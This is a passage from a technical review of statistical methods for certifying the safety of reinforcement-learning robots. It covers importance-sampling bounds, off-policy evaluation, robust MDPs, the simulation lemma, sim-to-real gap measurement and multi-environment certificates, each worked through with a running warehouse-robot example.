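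Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, suggest checking the "retained mass", which is the average of the weights after clipping. It equals 1 if the cap never takes effect, and any shortfall from 1 is the most that clipping can bias the estimate. In the example the retained mass is 0.7, so the estimate could be up to 30 percentage points too low, and it is exactly that far off when every run through B fails. Adding the shortfall to the bound makes it valid again, but loosens it by 30 points, far more than clipping could tighten it here.

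The engineers could instead put a lower bound on the probability of a clean rollout and subtract it from 100%. Clipping the weights then biases the violation estimate upward, so the bound stays valid. But every clean rollout contributes its weight to the estimate, so uneven weights add sampling error even when no rollout violates the rule. For the two-corridor data, the sample-variance version of Bernstein's inequality gives a lower bound of only 76% on the probability of a clean rollout. The resulting violation bound is 24%, nearly ten times the 2.5% from the ratio method.

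### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) developed a lower bound on the expected return of a policy that had not yet been run. Earlier methods for tasks with many steps gave an estimate but no confidence bound. The researchers developed the bound because companies wanted evidence that a new policy, such as one that chooses advertisements, was no worse than the current one before they risked using it.

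They tested the bound on 100,000 trajectories of a simplified mountain-car problem, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Returns ranged from 0 to 1, and trajectories had at most 20 steps. A weighted return could in principle reach about 2.5 billion (10^9.4), but the largest in the data was around 316 and the average was 0.191. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 and the sample-variance version of Bernstein's gave −129,703, although no true return can be below zero. Anderson's older inequality, whose lower bound depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

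The new method gave a bound of 0.154. It caps the weighted returns and applies the Bernstein-type inequality to the capped values. The best cap in this example was around 100. A high cap leaves the range too wide, while a low one discards too much of the return. Thomas and colleagues chose the cap using one-twentieth of the trajectories and calculated the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a cap that does not depend on the data it is applied to.

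A lower bound on return can safely ignore very large values that the sample missed, because weighted returns are never negative. An upper bound on violations can't ignore such missing values, because an unobserved event with a very large weight may be the accident that the engineers need to rule out.

Thomas and Brunskill's later paper, *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the variance by building on the doubly robust estimator, which predicts outcomes with a model and uses importance weights to correct the model's errors. Their estimates often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude below that of existing methods. This makes a point estimate more useful, but a certificate also requires a limit on how far the estimate can be from the truth.

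Another approach weights states and actions by how often each policy reaches them, instead of weighting whole trajectories. It can combine evidence from different routes to the same state, which ordinary importance sampling discards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Kallus and Uehara with showing that the lowest achievable variance then grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. Engineers can read action probabilities directly from the two policies, but they must estimate these visit frequencies. The survey also describes a 2024 method that smooths large weights logarithmically and gives bounds that remain valid when engineers use the same data to choose a policy.

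*PERRY* (2025) constructs confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, but *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes high-confidence off-policy evaluation as "relatively underdeveloped". The 2015 approach or a simple density ratio may be enough for a robot with few steps per episode and a policy close to the tested one. For long episodes, the newer estimators need less data but rely on more assumptions.

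### Data from an agent that is still learning

Each training rollout can change the policy that produces the next one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that data collected this way are not independent draws from one distribution. For example, after a near miss in corridor B, a learning robot may avoid B for the next thousand runs.

If no rollout contains a violation, this dependence does not weaken the guarantee on the policies' average violation probability. Let q₁, …, q_N be the violation probabilities of the successive policies, and let q̄ be their average. If the policies were fixed in advance, the probability of N clean rollouts would be the product of the terms 1 − qᵢ, which is at most (1 − q̄)^N. A martingale argument, which tracks the probability one rollout at a time, gives the same guarantee when each policy depends on earlier results. The robot's 3,000 clean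 training runs therefore still certify that the average violation probability of the policies used was at most 0.1%.

The deployed policy is only the last of the policies run during training. If it ran for the final 100 rollouts, those rollouts limit its own violation probability to 3%. If the agent is updated after the last rollout, the new policy has no rollouts of its own, and the average violation rate of the earlier policies does not limit its violation probability unless the engineers can bound how much the update changed the agent's behaviour.

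Adaptively collected data require special methods when the record includes violations or uneven weights. In *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, Bibaut and Kallus (2024) explain that the normal approximation behind many confidence intervals can fail, while the inequalities that adaptive algorithms usually rely on can be too conservative. One of their remedies reweights the data to keep the variance stable, and another uses intervals that remain valid however long the experiment runs.

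*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives a bound that engineers can compute from a single long run under a changing policy, but it assumes that a linear model can represent the values being estimated. If the deployed agent keeps learning, there is no fixed target policy to evaluate. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) points out that existing methods for adaptive behaviour policies assume a fixed target policy, and studies the case where both adapt.

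### Safety guarantees during training on humanoid and aerial robots

Mestres and colleagues tried to keep every policy in a training run close to its safety limit. At each update, their algorithm chooses the direction closest to the one that improves the reward most, subject to a condition meant to keep the policy safe. It must estimate both the reward and the safety condition from rollouts. An earlier version, in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), also reuses rollouts from previous policies by multiplying action-probability ratios.

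The new theorem covers biased estimates. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the safety limit by more than an allowance for bias and sampling error. To keep the sampling error in each update below e, the number of rollouts must be at least

2dB² ln(4d/δ)/e²,

where d is the number of policy parameters, B is the largest possible value of any component of the gradient estimate, and δ is the permitted chance of failure per update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, B = 1, e = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 32 billion rollouts for each update. The total chance of failure also grows in proportion to the number of updates.

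Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a Crazyflie drone to avoid obstacles. They trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on the real robots without further training. On the walking task, the method produced substantially fewer safety violations than standard PPO, a widely used training algorithm, with similar final reward. On the squatting task, it was also safer than two established algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. The real drone stayed inside its arena and avoided obstacles moving towards it.

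Mestres and colleagues call their guarantees "loose compared to the safety achieved in practice". Part of the looseness comes from discounting, which gives later steps less weight in the total cost. To turn a limit on discounted cost into a violation bound, the proof must allow for violations at the end of the episode, where they count least. For the humanoid's 500-step episodes, a discount factor of 0.99 would make the bound about 30 times as high as without discounting.

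They also list several sources of bias in their estimates: learned predictions of future cost, repeated optimisation steps on the PPO objective, and a discount term that practical algorithms leave out. More rollouts reduce the sampling error but not these biases, and they have no tight limits on how large the biases are. The experiments also used fewer rollouts than the theorem requires and did not meet its condition on step size. The low violation rates are therefore evidence about how these particular policies behave, but the theorem does not certify the deployed robots.

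### Choosing the policy or dataset that looked best

Choosing the policy with the lowest bound favours policies with lucky samples, which reduces confidence in that bound. The loss is greatest when all the candidates are equally good, as in an example by Vincent and colleagues with 100 identical policies. If the ranges of the policies' costs don't overlap, the choice doesn't reduce confidence, because luck can't change which policy is chosen. Engineers don't normally know which case applies, so they have to allow for the worst one.

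To keep an overall confidence of 1 − δ across m policies, Vincent and colleagues give each bound a permitted error of

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m).

This is the Šidák correction, a standard adjustment for testing several hypotheses. It loosens violation bounds only slightly because they depend on the logarithm of the permitted error. With 3,000 clean rollouts per candidate, the robot's limit rises from 0.10% to 0.18% for ten candidates and to 0.25% for 100. If all candidates face the same random test environments, their results are not independent, and the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, δ/m, applies. The engineers could also choose the winner with one set of rollouts and certify it with another, which needs no correction.

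Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on the Shadow Hand, a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain density and friction. They prepared 20 plans, ran each 30 times, and chose the plan with the lowest bound on the 70th percentile of cost. They wanted that bound to be correct at least 80% of the time. Over 500 repetitions of the whole procedure, only the corrected bound met this target.

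Selection among datasets is easier to overlook. Suppose the robot's true violation probability is 0.12%. A campaign of 3,000 rollouts has a 2.7% chance of containing no violations, which would falsely certify that the probability is at most 0.1%. If the engineers discard each campaign that has a violation and start again, the chance of getting a false certificate within 20 attempts is 42%. Stopping a campaign as soon as the results look favorable causes a similar problem.

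Confidence sequences provide bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, with the stated probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this property is equivalent to the bounds holding at any stopping time chosen from the data. Engineers can therefore stop collecting data whenever they like, but the record has to include the violations they discarded.

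### The error rate among issued certificates

A certification procedure can have a low overall error rate even when most of the certificates it issues are wrong. Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured this effect in *Certified Safety Curation* for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data without further exploration. Their method scores whole trajectories for safety, keeps those above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them. A trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget. Using 200 labeled trajectories, the method either certifies that at most 25% of the selected data are unsafe or issues no certificate.

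The theorem limits the probability that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong. The limit was 10%, and the highest rate in the tests was 7.8%. On Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of the draws of labelled trajectories. Every certificate it issued there was wrong, but because it issued so few, the result was consistent with the theorem.

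The error rate among issued certificates is the probability of a wrong certificate divided by the probability of any certificate, so it is at most δ/P(certificate). This limit is 15% on a navigation task where the method issues a certificate 65% of the time, and 43% on a running task where the certification rate is 23%. At rates of 10% or less, the formula gives no useful limit. Haroon and Fleming recommend reporting the estimated certification rate with each certificate, and derive a formula to estimate it from the same 200 labels.

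The robot's 95% confidence has the same limitation. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies with 3,000 rollouts each. Ten never violate the rule, and the rest violate it in 0.2% of rollouts. All ten safe policies pass, along with two or three of the others on average, so about a fifth of the policies certified at 0.1% exceed that rate. The share would be much smaller if most of the tested policies were safe.

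Haroon and Fleming's certificate covers the training data, but a policy trained on those data can be less safe than the data. For example, a dataset for a 20-step task might take 20% of its trajectories from an expert who always acts safely and the rest from an agent that acts safely with probability 0.7 at each step. A policy that imitates the whole dataset would learn the average probability, 0.76, and complete all 20 steps safely only 0.4% of the time. Selecting whole safe trajectories before training avoids this problem, but imitation can also fail for other reasons. On a simulated swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the trained policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20.

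To evaluate the policies directly, Haroon and Fleming ran them and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the new episodes. Across fifteen tasks, they put the probability of exceeding the budget at 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for policies that imitated all the data. They consider this kind of result the stronger statement about a particular policy, although it requires running the policy first.

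## Allowing for perturbed transitions

Even if the engineers test exactly the policy they will deploy, a customer's floor may have a different transition kernel from the test floor. If the engineers can bound how much the transition probabilities differ from those on the test floor, they can calculate the highest violation probability for any floor within that bound.

### The worst-case recursion

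A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition kernel with an uncertainty set containing every kernel the engineers consider possible. Researchers have worked on such models since the mid-2000s (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). U(s,a) is the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows after action a in state s. A common choice is every distribution within a total variation distance d of the one on the test floor.

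Let v_k(s) be the highest possible violation probability from state s with k steps left. In the hazard zone it is 1. Everywhere else v₀(s) = 0, and for k of 1 or more

v_k(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · max over p′ in U(s,a) of Σ_s′ p′(s′) v_(k−1)(s′).

The engineers start at the end of the episode and work backwards. At each state they look for the allowed distribution that puts the most weight on dangerous next states. This is easy with total variation, because they just move a probability of d from the safest next states to the most dangerous one. Twenty passes through the states cover the robot's whole episode.

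Suppose the robot has a 0.005% chance of entering the hazard zone at each step, which comes to 0.1% over 20 steps. If every transition can shift by a total variation of 0.1%, which is 20 times the original risk per step, the worst kernel raises the chance at each step to 0.105%. This chance applies at every step until the robot enters the zone, so the worst-case violation probability over 20 steps is about 2.1%. If every transition can shift by 1%, the probability is about 18%.

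This uncertainty set includes floors that could not exist, such as one that lets the robot jump into the hazard zone from the far side of the room. Suppose the engineers can show that the floor affects only the two steps beside the zone, and that the transition probabilities at those steps can shift by at most 1%. The worst case is then about 2.1%, the same as for a shift of 0.1% at all 20 steps.

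The recursion requires the test floor's transition probabilities, and the engineers have only 3,000 clean rollouts. They can still get a limit by imagining two copies of the robot, one on each floor, which make the same move whenever the two kernels allow it. The copies separate with probability at most d at each step, so they stay together for the whole episode with probability at least (1 − d)^T. A violation on the customer's floor requires either that the copies separate or that the copy on the test floor also violates the rule. Hence

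q′ ≤ ε + 1 − (1 − d)^T.

For d = 1% and 20 steps, this gives 0.1% + 18.2% = 18.3%, almost exactly the result of the recursion. This bound adds a shift term to the certified limit, whereas the ratio bounds of Cloete and colleagues multiply the limit. More test rollouts can reduce the certified 0.1% but not the 18.2% due to shift.

### Perturbations with a common cause

The recursion uses the worst distribution at each state, independently of those used at other states. An uncertainty set that permits this is called rectangular. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) distinguishes two common versions. In an sa-rectangular set, the worst case can be chosen independently for each state-action pair. It can also be chosen independently for each state in an s-rectangular set, but the distributions for different actions in the same state are linked.

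The choices can also vary over time. Grand-Clément gives each step of a finite episode its own copy of the states, so the same patch of floor can be slippery at step 3 but not at step 7.

Real friction doesn't behave like this. Suppose the robot spends ten of its 20 steps braking towards the hazard zone and the other ten pivoting beside it. A slippery floor adds one percentage point to the risk at each braking step, and a grippy floor adds the same at each pivoting step by making the robot swing too far. The whole floor is either slippery or grippy, so the worst real floor gives a violation probability of 9.7%. The recursion gives 18% because it assumes a slippery floor during braking and a grippy one during pivoting.

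The 18% is still a valid limit, since the rectangular set contains every real floor along with the imaginary ones. If slippery floors were worse at all 20 steps, a single floor could produce the full 18%, so linking the transitions would not lower the bound.

Linking the perturbations across states can make the calculation much harder. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* notes that, with no restriction on the set of allowed transitions, computing the worst-case cost of even one policy is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, so no known algorithm handles every large case in a reasonable time. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that finding the best policy is hard even when the set is convex.

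These results concern sets that may link many transitions in complicated ways. If friction is the only unknown, the engineers can calculate the violation probability for a hundred friction values and take the highest, though they still need an argument that covers the values in between.

Some linked sets keep the recursion manageable. In an r-rectangular set, every transition is a known mixture of r shared distributions, each of which varies within its own set. A change in one shared distribution therefore affects many states together. "Lightning does not strike twice" sets limit the number of transitions that can deviate. If at most two of the robot's 20 steps can move by 1%, the limit is 2.1% wherever those two steps fall, and the recursion only has to track the number of deviations left.

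### Training under worst-case constraints

Engineers can also use an uncertainty set to choose a policy. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, they look for the policy with the best worst-case reward among those that satisfy every safety constraint under the worst-case transitions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) defines the worst case separately for the reward and for each constraint. For the robot, thick carpet might be worst for speed and wet tile worst for safety. Engineers would then judge the policy by its speed on carpet and its safety on tile, even though no customer has both floors.

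Many standard algorithms subtract a weighted penalty for each constraint violation from the reward and optimize the result. This works reliably under strong duality, which guarantees that the right weights lead to the same optimum as the original constraints. Strong duality can fail when different kernels are worst for reward and for safety. The 2025 paper presents a method that does not depend on strong duality.

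A policy that solves such a problem keeps its expected cost under the threshold for every kernel in the set. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, the threshold is also a violation bound, by the inequality from Wachi and colleagues. But practical training only approximates the solution, and the kernel for the customer's floor may lie outside the set. Tangri and Calliess raise a similar objection to SPiDR, a 2025 method that adds a penalty wherever several randomized simulators disagree. They point out that its guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy in its actual environment. They prefer to certify each policy with data from that environment.

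### The simulation lemma

Many analyses of imperfect simulators rely on the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits how much a policy's expected total reward can differ between two environments whose transitions are close. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward function is the same in both environments, and no transition differs by a total variation of more than d, then

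|V − V′| ≤ γ d H².

Here V and V′ are the policy's expected discounted rewards in the two environments. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and every other step as 0, the same formula bounds the change in the expected discounted number of unsafe steps. The horizon appears twice because an error can occur at any of about H steps and affect the rewards of about H later ones.

For γ = 0.95 and d = 1%, the lemma allows a difference of 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 20. For γ = 0.99 and the same d, it allows a difference of 99 on a scale from 0 to 100, which makes the bound nearly useless.

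The formula can be improved. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual proof counts the same probability more than once. It adds a new error of size d at every step, and after enough steps the errors add up to more than the entire distribution. But a rollout that has already diverged can't diverge again. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two state distributions, which keeps at least a fraction 1 − d of its size at each step. With equal rewards, their bound is

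|V − V′| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Original lemma, d = 1% | Lobel and Parr, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 398 | 133 |

This bound cannot be improved, even in its constants. To prove this, Lobel and Parr construct two environments that differ by exactly the amount the bound allows. In the first, an agent in a state with reward 1 stays there forever. In the second, it falls with probability d at each step into a state with reward 0 and never leaves. A robot that can slip into a hazard zone and get stuck there is in a similar situation. The original lemma is the best linear approximation to the new bound when d is small, so the improvement matters mainly for large shifts and long horizons. Over the robot's 20 steps, the same overlap argument lowers the shift term only from 20%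 to 18.2%.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that progress has to come from how engineers train a simulator, because better analysis of a given gap cannot help. That is right if the engineers know only the largest gap, d, but they can get a tighter limit if they also know where the gaps are. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average total variation over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator. In the example where only two of the robot's 20 steps can change, by 1% each, the average is 0.1%, which is why the limit was the same as for a uniform shift of 0.1%. The engineers can count the visits in their own simulator, but they still have to measure the gap at the states and actions visited.

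### Measuring the gap state by state

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. For each state and command, their gap function gives an upper limit on the difference between the model's predicted next state and the simulator's average next state.

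In their main example, a small wheeled robot called a TurtleBot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They spread sample points so densely that every state is within 0.017 of one. At each point they try 441 combinations of forward and turning speed, run the simulator 1,000 times for each, and measure the gap between the average result and the mathematical model's prediction. An optimization program finds a function that lies above all the measured gaps and has the lowest possible peak. They add margins for sampling error and for the states between sample points. The second margin depends on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to the next. They then design a controller that works in the model for any disturbance up to the size of the gap.

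Their earlier method treated the simulator as noise-free. With the controller from that method, 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting position ended in a collision, compared with none of 1,000 with the new controller. By the clean-sample formula, the new controller's collision probability from that position is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

The paper's own guarantee is harder to use as a safety certificate. The expected trajectory reaches the target and avoids the obstacles with a "95.95% guarantee", where the percentage is the confidence that the gap function is correct. An expected trajectory is an average, and it can miss an obstacle that many individual runs hit. The proof also limits the sampling error for one state and command at a time, but the controller relies on the gap function at all of them together. Finally, the measured gap is between a model and a simulator, which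 Sangeerth and colleagues assume is close to reality. They leave measurements on real robots to future work.

The method also found little variation between states. The TurtleBot's position gap is about 0.112 almost everywhere, although the robot can move at most 0.01 in one time step. In the second example, a pendulum, the gap in angular velocity stays between about 0.106 and 0.126. To confine the uncertainty to a few risky states, engineers would need a gap function that is much lower elsewhere.

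They also could not put this gap in average next states directly into the worst-case recursion, because a small gap does not imply a small total variation distance. Two transitions can have the same average next state but very different chances of a large slip.

### Training a quadrotor on a simplified model

Sometimes engineers know the cause of the gap because they introduced it. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) train a policy for a quadrotor drone on a reduced-order model, which leaves out part of the physics. In this model, the drone immediately reaches any pitch angle the policy commands. In the full model, a separate controller has to turn the drone towards that angle, with some tracking error during the turn.

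Let ε be the violation limit in the reduced model. The theorem says that the violation probability in the full model is at most

ε + L(e₀ + bD)/(1 − r).

L is the total variation that each unit of tracking error can add to the drone's movement in one step, and e₀ is the initial error. r is the fraction of the error that remains after each step. D is the expected total change in the commands during the episode, and b is the error that each unit of change creates.

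The proof limits the total variation at each step to L times the expected tracking error, then adds up the steps. Because each error shrinks by the factor r at every step, its total contribution is at most 1/(1 − r) times its original size. If L is 0.01 per degree, the initial error is zero, the commands change by 20 degrees in total, b is 0.1 and r is 0.8, the bound rises by 10 percentage points. If the controller instead halves the error at each step, so that r is 0.5, the bound rises by 4 points.

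The formula does not include the number of steps. If the commands settle down, D stops growing and a longer episode adds nothing to the shift term. With a fixed total variation at every step, the limit instead rises towards 100% as the episode gets longer.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where the drone flies in a vertical plane and had to reach a target on the edge of the safe region. They varied the controller's natural frequency, which sets how fast it responds, from 2 to 12 radians per second, and its damping ratio from 0.2 to 1.0. They ran 100 episodes from different starting conditions for each combination. Violations occurred only when the frequency was 5 radians per second or less and the damping ratio was 0.6 or less, where the tracking error was also largest.

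This supports the theorem's qualitative prediction that better tracking makes the transfer safer. It does not test the size of the bound, because Rabiei and colleagues never calculate its value. The published equations for the simulated drone contain no noise, so two slightly different pitch angles lead to two different next states. The total variation distance between those states is 1 however small the difference in angle, so no finite L exists and the bound has no finite value. The training program also limited the average safety cost per step, while the theorem requires a limit on the total over the episode. For a controller with no violations in the 100 test runs, those runs alone support an upper limit of 3% on the chance of a violation per run, at 95% confidence.

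### Sampling in perturbed simulators

An engineer with a simulator can change its physics and rerun the agent, without needing a formula for how errors accumulate. In CORE-RL, GS and colleagues did this for a simulated car that has to reach a goal without exceeding a budget of 100 for safety costs. They independently multiplied the car's mass and friction by 0.75, 1 or 1.25 and ran 10,000 episodes in each of the nine settings.

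GS and colleagues tested four policies. Two were trained with the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, which ignore safety costs, and two with "Lagrangian" versions of the same algorithms, which penalize those costs during training. An episode failed if the car missed the goal or exceeded the safety budget. The researchers accepted a policy in a setting only if its certified limit on the failure probability was at most 5%.

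GS and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction to get 90% confidence in all nine limits together, allowing each limit an error probability of 10%/9, or about 1.1%.

| Policy | Observed failure rates | Certified limits | Settings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.2–21.6% | 19.1–22.6% | 0 of 9 |
| TRPO | 17.4–21.9% | 18.3–22.9% | 0 of 9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.8–18.1% | 11.6–19.0% | 0 of 9 |
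| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6–5.3% | 5.1–5.8% | 0 of 9 |

No policy passed the test in any setting, including the one with the original mass and friction. Three of the policies were far over the 5% threshold. TRPO-Lagrangian was so close to it that its result depended on the sample size and the correction. Without the correction, it would have passed in five of the nine settings. In the setting with an observed failure rate of 4.6%, it would have passed with the correction if about 16,000 episodes had been run at the same rate. With the lightest car on the most slippery surface, the observed rate was 5.25%, so more episodes at that rate would not have helped.

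As friction rose, PPO and TRPO failed more often, while PPO-Lagrangian failed less often, mainly because it reached the goal more reliably. An engineer who assumed that slippery surfaces are always the most dangerous, and tested only those, would have underestimated the failure rates of PPO and TRPO.

Delaying commands had an even less intuitive effect. With a delay of five time steps, PPO's failure rate fell from 19.5% to 12.4%. TRPO-Lagrangian passed in seven of the 12 combinations of delay and action noise, including all three with the longest delay but none of the three without a delay. The paper's text describes this policy as unreliable under delays, but its tables contradict that.

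Sampling can give much lower limits than worst-case algebra. In a simulator without randomness, even a small change in mass can raise the total variation to 1 and the algebraic limit to 100%. In the tests, however, TRPO-Lagrangian's observed failure rate stayed within half a percentage point of its rate at the original mass and friction. The limits differ because the algebraic limit must hold for every kernel within the stated distance, including those that push the car towards danger at every step, while sampling measures the effect of one change on one policy.

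The algebra covers the whole uncertainty set, while the CORE-RL limits apply only to the nine combinations tested. None of those combinations has a friction multiplier of 0.9, and a car with that multiplier could fail more often than one at either 0.75 or 1.

Other tests in the same paper show that intermediate conditions can be worse than extreme ones. GS and colleagues also made "mild" and "hard" changes to the layout of the car's surroundings. TRPO failed in 20% of episodes with the original layout, 95% with mild changes and 67% with hard ones. Testing only the original and hard layouts would have missed the worst result.

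To cover the values between grid points, engineers need an assumption about how the failure rate varies. If they can show that it never rises with friction, an upper limit on the rate at the lowest friction also holds at every higher friction. If they can show that it changes by at most 0.4 percentage points for each change of 0.1 in the friction multiplier, the failure rate at any multiplier between 0.75 and 1 is within half a percentage point of the rate at one of those two grid points, for the same mass. The measured rates can't establish either assumption, because the failure rate could peak narrowly between two grid points without affecting the rate at either. Drawing mass and friction at random for each episode avoids the gaps, but again limits only the average failure rate.

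A finer grid reduces the distance between settings, but the number of rollouts it requires grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Testing the wheeled robot at three values of each of six physical parameters would require 729 settings and, at 3,000 rollouts each, about 2.2 million rollouts. The correction for multiple settings raises the limit much more slowly. If every rollout is clean, the limit for each setting at 95% overall confidence is 0.32% for 729 settings, compared with 0.17% for nine and 0.1% for one.

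## Allowing for new start states, tasks and environments

The robot's 3,000 clean runs in one building are weak evidence of how safe it will be in the next. Engineers can bound the risk across buildings they haven't tested if the ones they test are a random sample of those where the robot will work. If the customers' buildings come from a different distribution, the engineers have to reweight the results or allow for the worst mixture of buildings.

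### Many runs or many buildings

Suppose the engineers run 60 rollouts in each of 50 buildings, drawn at random from the same distribution as the customers' buildings, and see no violations in any of the 3,000. A tested building may still have a small violation probability that its 60 rollouts did not reveal, and the sample may include none of the dangerous buildings.

Suppose an agent completes m runs in each of n randomly drawn buildings without a violation. A building is risky if its violation probability per run is above v, and r is the share of buildings that are risky. In a risky building, all m runs are free of violations with probability at most (1 − v)^m. Setting this bound to 5% gives v = 4.9% for 60 runs. With v set this way, a randomly drawn building has a clean record with probability at most 1 − 0.95r, and all n buildings have clean records with probability at most (1 − 0.95r)^n.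 Setting this second bound to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit on the share of risky buildings.

| Buildings × runs in each | Limit on the share of risky buildings | "Risky" means a violation probability above | Limit for one run in a new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 300 | 27% | 1.0% | 26% |
| 50 × 60 | 6.1% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 300 × 10 | 1.0% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.11% | 95% | 0.10% |

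The last column is an upper bound on the average violation probability over all buildings. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as if the engineers had made only one run in each building. More runs in the same buildings cannot lower it, because each building might be always safe or always dangerous, in which case the first run already shows which. Making 100 times as many clean runs in the same 50 buildings could lower the 4.9% to 0.05%, but it would not change the 6.1% or the 5.8%. The number of environments therefore usually sets the bound.

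### Certificates for unseen tasks

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) gives probabilistic guarantees for Markov decision processes that an agent did not encounter in training but that come from the same distribution. According to *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026), that analysis assumes that the policy's performance in each sampled task is known exactly. Engineers normally have only an estimate. If 1% of runs in a building fail, there is a 55% chance that 60 runs will show no failures, and anyone who treated the observed rate as exact would then take the failure rate to be zero.

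Schnitzer and colleagues include this estimation error in the certificate. A task in their work is a whole environment, with its own dynamics, goal and start states. The user picks a performance threshold B, such as a 95% success rate. For each of n sampled tasks, the method uses rollouts to compute a lower bound on performance that is wrong with probability at most β, and k is the number of tasks whose lower bound is below B. The certificate is a limit r on the share of all tasks in which the policy performs worse than B, found by solving

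P(Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K) − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P(Bin(n, r) ≤ n − K).

Bin(n, r) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability r. The first term is the probability that at least K of the n − k remaining lower bounds are correct. Setting K below n − k allows a few of them to be wrong. Dividing the error probability δ by n + 1 lets the user try every K and keep the one that gives the lowest r.

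Their simplest example is an agent that must take five steps to reach a goal. It slips with probability p at each step, and a slip ends the episode, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)^5. Each task has its own p. Because they chose the distribution of p, they could compute the true share of tasks whose success probability exceeds any given threshold. They confirmed that the certificate, computed from 250 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, stayed below that share.

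The experiments also included a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots whose mass and size varied, and a navigation task with changing instructions. Most of these used 50 to 200 tasks with 100 to 1,000 rollouts each, with δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001. The certified values were conservative in every case when compared with true curves estimated from 10 million trajectories per environment. In the grid world, the certificates were also tighter than those from an earlier method that builds a model of the environment. That method must divide its error probability among all the transitions in the model, so its bounds loosened further on a larger grid.

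The walking robots' policies received the robot's mass and size as inputs, information that a deployed robot may lack. The certificates for these robots also apply only to average return, so they do not limit the probability of a violation.

The formula is fairly loose when every task passes. With the settings above, it gives r = 20% for 50 tasks and 7.2% for 200, while the calculation in the table gives 8.8% and 2.3% at the same 99% confidence. The table's calculation is tighter because it counts each task as a single trial that either passes or fails its rollout test, so it needs no separate allowance for the number of incorrect lower bounds. When some tasks fail, the same approach gives a bound equal to the Clopper–Pearson limit on the failure rate divided by 1 − β.

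Schnitzer and colleagues suggest certifying individual runs for medical decisions, where a single failure may be unacceptable, and certifying tasks for a warehouse robot that may make occasional mistakes but has to perform well over months.

Both calculations require sampled environments that played no part in training, because a policy may have fitted its training environments by luck. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, avoid setting environments aside. Their method trains a randomized policy to minimize an upper bound on its expected cost in new environments, computed from the same examples. They applied it to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a small drone flying among real obstacles. For costs between 0 and 1, a standard PAC-Bayes bound adds

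√((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

to the average cost in the n examples, where KL is the divergence of the trained policy distribution from one fixed before training. With 50 environments and 95% confidence, this margin is at least 24 percentage points, even if training changes nothing. The 50 clean buildings gave a limit of 5.8%, so it is worth reserving some environments for testing if the engineers can afford to.

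All these guarantees assume that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Schnitzer and colleagues leave a shift in that distribution to future work. If the engineers know that no kind of building is more than twice as common among customers as in the sample, they can multiply by the largest density ratio as before, which raises the 6.1% to 12.2% and the 5.8% to 11.6%.

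### One weight per episode

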